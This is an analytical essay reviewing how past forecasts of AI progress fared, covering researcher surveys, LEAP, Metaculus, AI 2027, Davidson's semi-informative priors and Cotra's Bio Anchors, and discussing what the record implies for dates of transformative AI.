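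The researcher surveys suggest a further reason. They asked about essays, code, contest problems and theorems separately, and respondents' dates ranged from the 2020s to the 2060s, as if each task needed its own breakthrough. Successive versions of one kind of system, the large language model, reached all of these milestones within about five years. Epoch AI finds that scores on different benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they reflect a single underlying ability. When that ability improves faster than expected, forecasts for many tasks fail at once. Todd made a related error about mathematics, expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

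Some of AI Digest's forecasters also wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because hacking ability would attract unwelcome attention. Others said that the test looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from its past scores.

### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known people were too confident in the other direction, expecting change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2026 hospitals used AI on many kinds of scan but employed more radiologists than in 2016. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That became roughly true inside Anthropic, but not across the software industry by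 his deadline.

*Timeline of AI timelines*, a page on the wiki Sebastian, records that Elon Musk said in November 2023 that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within three years. The deadline passed nine days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast was so loosely worded that it was unlikely to be wrong on every reading. It was arguably right about mathematics, but AI systems still could not do most people's jobs unaided, so it failed on any reading that covers intelligence in general.

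Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, published a more detailed attempt in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. His essay *What 2026 Looks Like* told the story of the next five years. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him and called it "frighteningly accurate". He had expected:

- excitement and large revenues in 2023, and training runs that cost $100 million or more;
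- a fight between the United States and China over chips, which he put in 2024 and which came in 2022;
- a shift by 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work for longer before answering, in groups that check one another's output;
- useful AI assistants in 2026.

He was wrong about several things outside the technology itself. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but new factories were late and the shortage got worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda to split Americans into separate internets by political belief, which mostly did not happen. He also predicted that companies would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He recalls having ruled out self-driving cars as well, but driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities by 2026.

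The essay's record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The author helped grade the essay, and he says that some of it was not quantitative enough to judge and that he was lucky with the exact years. People reread it, like H. G. Wells's novel about atomic energy, because so much of it came true, and nobody has graded the other stories about 2026 that people wrote in 2021.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to test because it put dates and numbers on many events. Todd cites their later estimate that the world has moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, an event it placed in December 2026, 20 months after publication, would arrive between about February and August 2027. That is a small error for this field, and most forecasts at the time predicted much slower progress. The scenario also underestimated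 how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Revenue, jobs and economic growth

Revenue was the most consistent underestimate outside the benchmarks. AI Digest's forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The forecasts were too low mainly because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, while many forecasters assumed growth of two to three times. Epoch AI considered whether the question had misled them, since its starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old. But even the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given at most $19.2 billion at the growth they assumed. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be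 too high.

The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. A few expected more than 5% because they thought job losses would alarm people.

Forecasts of employment and economic growth did better. According to Todd, most forecasters expected no large effect on either by now, and there has been none. Kokotajlo also predicted that AI would not have raised economic growth by 2026. But these forecasts show little skill, because the "no change" baseline is nearly always right about the whole economy over two years, whatever the technology.

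Companies and consumers can spend heavily on AI long before it changes national statistics, because even $100 billion a year is a small part of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Hospitals kept their radiologists after computers became able to read scans, because reading scans is only part of the job. The writer Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI is becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks its results largely support him, except possibly on revenue.

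### Do the graded questions favour what is easy to measure?

Forecasters may look too cautious only because graders check benchmarks, which AI companies work hard to beat. Epoch AI partly agrees. RE-Bench tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and work on many things at once, so a system can pass the benchmark without being able to do the research.

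The objection explains only part of the record. Forecasters were too hopeful about some things that are harder to measure, including laundry, propaganda and public concern. But they were too cautious about revenue, which is money that customers chose to spend, and about one of the most worrying risks. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high, and it did. The ratings for hacking and for acting autonomously also went up, and forecasters had given those increases 60% and 65%. The median forecasts on these three questions have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time.

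Nobody could grade the forecast for the fourth area, persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in 2025. Some of LEAP's questions may prove equally hard to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 72.7% of experts, but only 48.6% of the public, think AI will make people better at solving problems. More than two-thirds of experts think it will make people worse at forming relationships. Researchers would have to agree on how to measure both abilities before they could say who was right.

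Experts' answers can also be misreported. *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert gives a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outdoes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this misrepresents their answers. The figure is among the panel's most relevant to transformative AI, but also among its least reliable.

The Millennium Prize problems count against the objection, because nobody had an answer key and no company could have practised on the solution. But mathematics is also the field in which a machine can check its own work most reliably. A program can verify whether a proof is valid, so developers can train AI systems on millions of attempts without paying people to mark them. Coding is similar, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Benchmarks, like training, need clear answers, so the sceptic is right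 that graded questions lean towards the skills in which AI improves fastest. A forecaster who raised every estimate after the surprises in mathematics would probably overshoot on work such as management or nursing, where it can take months to find out whether someone did well.

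## What the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It would have to do much of the work whose results take months to check, as well as the mathematics and coding in which AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected. Few survey organisers ask about it in those words. Most ask when AI will be able to do what people do, and they define that in different ways.

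### Present forecasts

The table draws on the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the spring 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, and the Metaculus crowd forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the views of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which the table also includes. The company leaders' dates come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

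| Forecasters | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AI outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work | 80% chance by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens |
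| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 80% chance by 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happens |
| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | One AI system passes several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it | Median date of November 2030 |
| Leaders of AI companies | By late 2025 | Human-level or superhuman AI | 2026–2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows progress |

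LEAP has the most exact definition. A company must be selling a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the likely year if that happens. The experts' date of 2050 therefore assumes that this happens. Combining the two answers gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

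That is later than the researchers' date of 2047, although LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work and its panelists had seen two more years of fast progress. Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume science would continue without major disruption, while LEAP's question also depends on what other panelists will concede. Sarma and colleagues add that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people optimistic about the field. But LEAP's economists, policy specialists and computer scientists gave similar forecasts, so the wording of the questions probably matters more than the mix of people.

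One LEAP question comes close to asking about transformative AI. It asks panelists to spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or, according to LEAP's first report, the industrial revolution. In spring 2026 the average chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040 was 35% among experts and about 32% among superforecasters. The same experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. Either they think AI can transform society before it can do all desk work, or the wording affected their answers, as it did when AI Impacts asked about tasks and occupations.

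The Metaculus date comes from about 1,900 forecasters, but it has not been stable. In early 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By that autumn it had moved to June 2033, and a year later it was back in 2030. The resolution rule did not change.

Company leaders know their unreleased systems better than outsiders do, but they also need investors. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists Dario Amodei's forecast as 2026–2027, at the early end of the range.

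### Which past technologies AI resembles

Much of the disagreement over these dates is about which reference class to use. Forecasters often underestimated progress in computing but expected results from fusion and gene therapy decades too soon.

The case for comparing AI to computing rests on how AI improves. Developers can measure the computing power they use, it has grown steadily for years, and they can test a change to a program far faster than a change to a reactor. When a reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, objected that forecasts of AGI just extrapolate a trend, Alexander replied that extrapolation had worked well for computer chips, American economic output and solar panels. He argued that if AI is equally likely to fall behind its trend, stay on it or run ahead of it, there is about a two-thirds chance of AGI within five to ten years.

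The equal thirds are an assumption, and even a very steady trend can end, as the one in American energy use did in 1973. The argument also depends on more computing power being enough to produce AGI. Another reader noted that an investment crash could stop companies from building chip factories, which would hold the growth of computing power roughly constant. Alexander thought a crash would cause a delay of only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would carry on.

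Sceptics who compare transformative AI to fusion note that early AI forecasts were decades too optimistic. They add that the world usually changes slowly, and they expect a "long tail" of tasks that still need people after AI can do most mental work. Gene therapy researchers similarly knew which genes to replace long before they could deliver working copies safely.

Changes in the expected dates give some evidence. The expected date for fusion power slipped for two decades. The date by which AI researchers expect machines to do every task has moved closer since 2016, and LEAP's panelists raised their estimates of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026. AI resembled fusion for its first half-century but has resembled computing in the past decade. It could resemble fusion again if further progress depends on something that computing power does not supply.

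Both sides may be right about different things. Capability may advance as computing did, while the economic effect arrives late, as gene therapy's effect on medicine has. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the worried group and 90% among the sceptics. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Displacing humans is a much stronger claim than transforming the economy, and the institute chose these people because they disagreed, but the two groups still largely agreed about AI's capability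 while disagreeing about its consequences.

Recent evidence on work also fits this split. A study reported by Ars Technica in October 2026 and summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that coding agents produced more code but did not increase the amount of finished software, because people still had to review the code. Revenue fits less well, since customers have spent more on AI, and sooner, than most forecasters predicted.

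AI research may adopt new AI faster than other fields, because a laboratory that builds an AI researcher can use it the same day, without waiting for customers or regulators. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning a system so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They estimate that AI already makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They base that figure on METR's estimate of about 2 times, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the speedup will come first in AI capabilities, and hospitals, courts and power companies would still have to decide how to use them.

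### Counting years of failure

Davidson tried to avoid the choice between computing and fusion by ignoring how close AI seems to human ability. The method uses only how long people have tried and failed, plus a rough idea of how hard such projects are. It builds on a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of past sunrises alone.

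Suppose that each year since 1956, when AI became a field, was one attempt at AGI with the same unknown chance of success. With a uniform prior, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Researchers had failed for 70 years by 2026, so the chance that they fail for ten more is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

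The terms in between cancel. The chance of success within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

The same calculation gives 12% for any project that people have pursued for 70 years without success, and people have pursued fusion power for about that long. It also gives absurd results for the early years of a project. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

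Davidson instead chooses the first year's chance of success from past technologies. If that chance is 1 in N (N = 2 gives the uniform prior) and the rest of Laplace's reasoning stays the same, the chance of success within ten years after n years of failure is 10/(N + n + 9). After 70 years of failure, the ten-year chance falls to 5.6% if N is 100, 2.6% if N is 300, and 0.9% if N is 1,000. Those 70 years have little effect on the forecast of someone who thought the project hard from the start, since they lower a yearly chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370. Davidson therefore treats the failure so far as weak evidence that AGI is distant.

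Years may also be the wrong unit for counting attempts. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that Davidson also counted each 1% rise in total researcher-years, or in the computing power of the largest training run, as an attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that this computing power had doubled 30 times since 1956 and would double ten more times by 2036. With a uniform prior and one attempt per doubling, the chance is 1 − 31/41, or 24%, which is twice the figure for years. The chance is higher because the next decade would contain a quarter of the doublings between 1956 and 2036 but only an eighth of the years.

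Davidson's own results show the same effect. These are the chances of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, for three values of the first year's chance:

| What counts as an attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

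Davidson averaged over these, with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18% by 2036.

A critic commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" at AGI is not a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. Davidson concedes that the method ignores how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving, which many people consider the best evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term figures too high, since AI then fell far short of AGI. Given the progress since, it probably makes them too low.

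### Comparing AI with brains and evolution

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did use evidence about how fast AI was improving. Her 2020 report asked when AI would cause a transition as impressive as the industrial revolution, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She worked in four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra based several guesses on biology. One started from the computation in a human brain, and the largest, 10⁴⁵ operations, covered all the animal brains in the history of evolution.
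2. Average the guesses, with more weight on the plausible ones.
3. Estimate the growth of "effective compute", by combining growth in spending, the falling price of computation, and better methods that get more out of each operation.
4. Find the year in which a company could afford a large enough training run.

The median date for transformative AI in Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast was about 2053. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with data up to 2025. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

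GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations to train, and the gap to transformative AI was around twelve powers of ten. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, so one large error in the growth rate can move a forecast by a decade. John Crox reviewed a later model by Davidson that built on Cotra's. When he put the measured growth into it, the forecast date for AGI was 2030.

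Cotra's estimate of how fast methods improve came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Even the original rate would have been far too low, since later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

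Another reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected a different cause, suggesting that Cotra might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date if the figure had been higher. Alexander answered that she had little room to adjust because only one suitable study existed. The reader replied that she did have room, since she changed about five other things when she moved her date to about 2040 in 2022, but nothing on record settles the disagreement.

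Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander judges the 2053 date against newer forecasts. Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra assumed, but it is not yet known whether transformative AI needs the amount of computation she took from biology.

Cotra also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now commonly forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, attributed this narrow spread to using single values for uncertain inputs. A range for each growth rate would have given early dates more weight, even with the same best guess.

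### What forecasters can do

Researchers have tested some ways of improving these forecasts against outcomes. Others rest on reasoning alone.

| Practice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Put "no change" and an extended trend beside opinions | Shown by outcomes | Trends beat experts on five of six energy costs, and individuals in the 2022 tournament beat neither baseline |
| Use the median of a group, not one person's view | Shown by outcomes, on questions of two or three years | The 2022 median was about one standard deviation better than a typical participant |
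| Prefer the median to the mean | Only reasoned | The better choice depends on how often surprises happen |
| Ask in several wordings and report the spread | Only reasoned | Wording moved researchers' dates by 17 years or more, but nobody knows which wording is more accurate |
| Fix a resolution rule in advance | Only reasoned | It makes grading possible, but nobody has shown that it makes forecasts better |
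| Forecast capability and adoption separately | Only reasoned | Outcomes show that the two go wrong in different ways, but nobody has tested whether splitting them helps |

A LEAP question from 2026 shows how a baseline can help. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would have taken a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had just estimated that this length, as measured by METR, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would reach about 5.5 to 6.5 hours by 31 December. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model.

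A trend line does not show what level of capability would make AI transformative. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear how long a task AI must handle before a company could do without its software engineers, or whether any length would be enough. They now also extrapolate other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. Forecasters of transformative AI should likewise publish the trend separately from their guess about the level required, so that others can check each one.

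Reporting the spread of expert forecasts means including each expert's own uncertainty as well as the differences between experts. On LEAP's questions, these each account for about half of the total variation, so a chart of the experts' median answers leaves out about half of it.

LEAP's reported 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 shows the risk of relying on one wording. The organisers asked panelists to predict how the panel would describe the world in 2030, then reported the average answer as the probability of the scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the long question. The organisers changed their wording. titotal recommends asking directly for the chance of each scenario and adding separate questions that can be scored.

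Resolution rules for transformative AI should also cover its effects, because an AI system could pass Metaculus's two-hour conversation test and change the economy very little. A better question would be whether world output will grow by more than, say, 10% in any year before 2050, which statisticians could answer. Metaculus users already treat AGI and its economic effects separately. Thirty-five of them forecast world economic growth five years after AGI, with a median of 7.4% a year and a one-in-four chance of 3.4% or less, which is close to today's rate.

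### Whether to move every date earlier

Forecasters have underestimated AI on most of the benchmark questions settled since 2021. The main objection to moving every forecast date for transformative AI earlier as a result is that most of the errors came from one surprise, the pace of language models, which is weak evidence about robots, drug trials or how quickly companies reorganise.

Adjusting today's forecast dates for past errors would also count the same surprise twice, because researchers and LEAP's superforecasters have already revised their forecasts. We can't tell from past errors whether these revisions have gone far enough.

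The AI Futures Project shows how much careful people can change their forecasts when they update on each surprise. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole group expected a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that changed their minds.

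Bold public forecasts have not done well enough to justify a general shift either. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks one of five settled predictions as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims.

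The objection applies equally to moving dates later. Alexander points out that people often treat an uncertain forecast as a reason to assume that nothing much will happen, although an uncertain date can be wrong in either direction. The next few years will not settle the matter either. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement about the danger from AI. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

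The case for forecasting an earlier date is much stronger in mathematics and coding, where forecasts below the trend have usually proved too low. Nursing, management and economic growth have no comparable record of underestimates, so a wider range of dates is easier to defend there than an earlier date.
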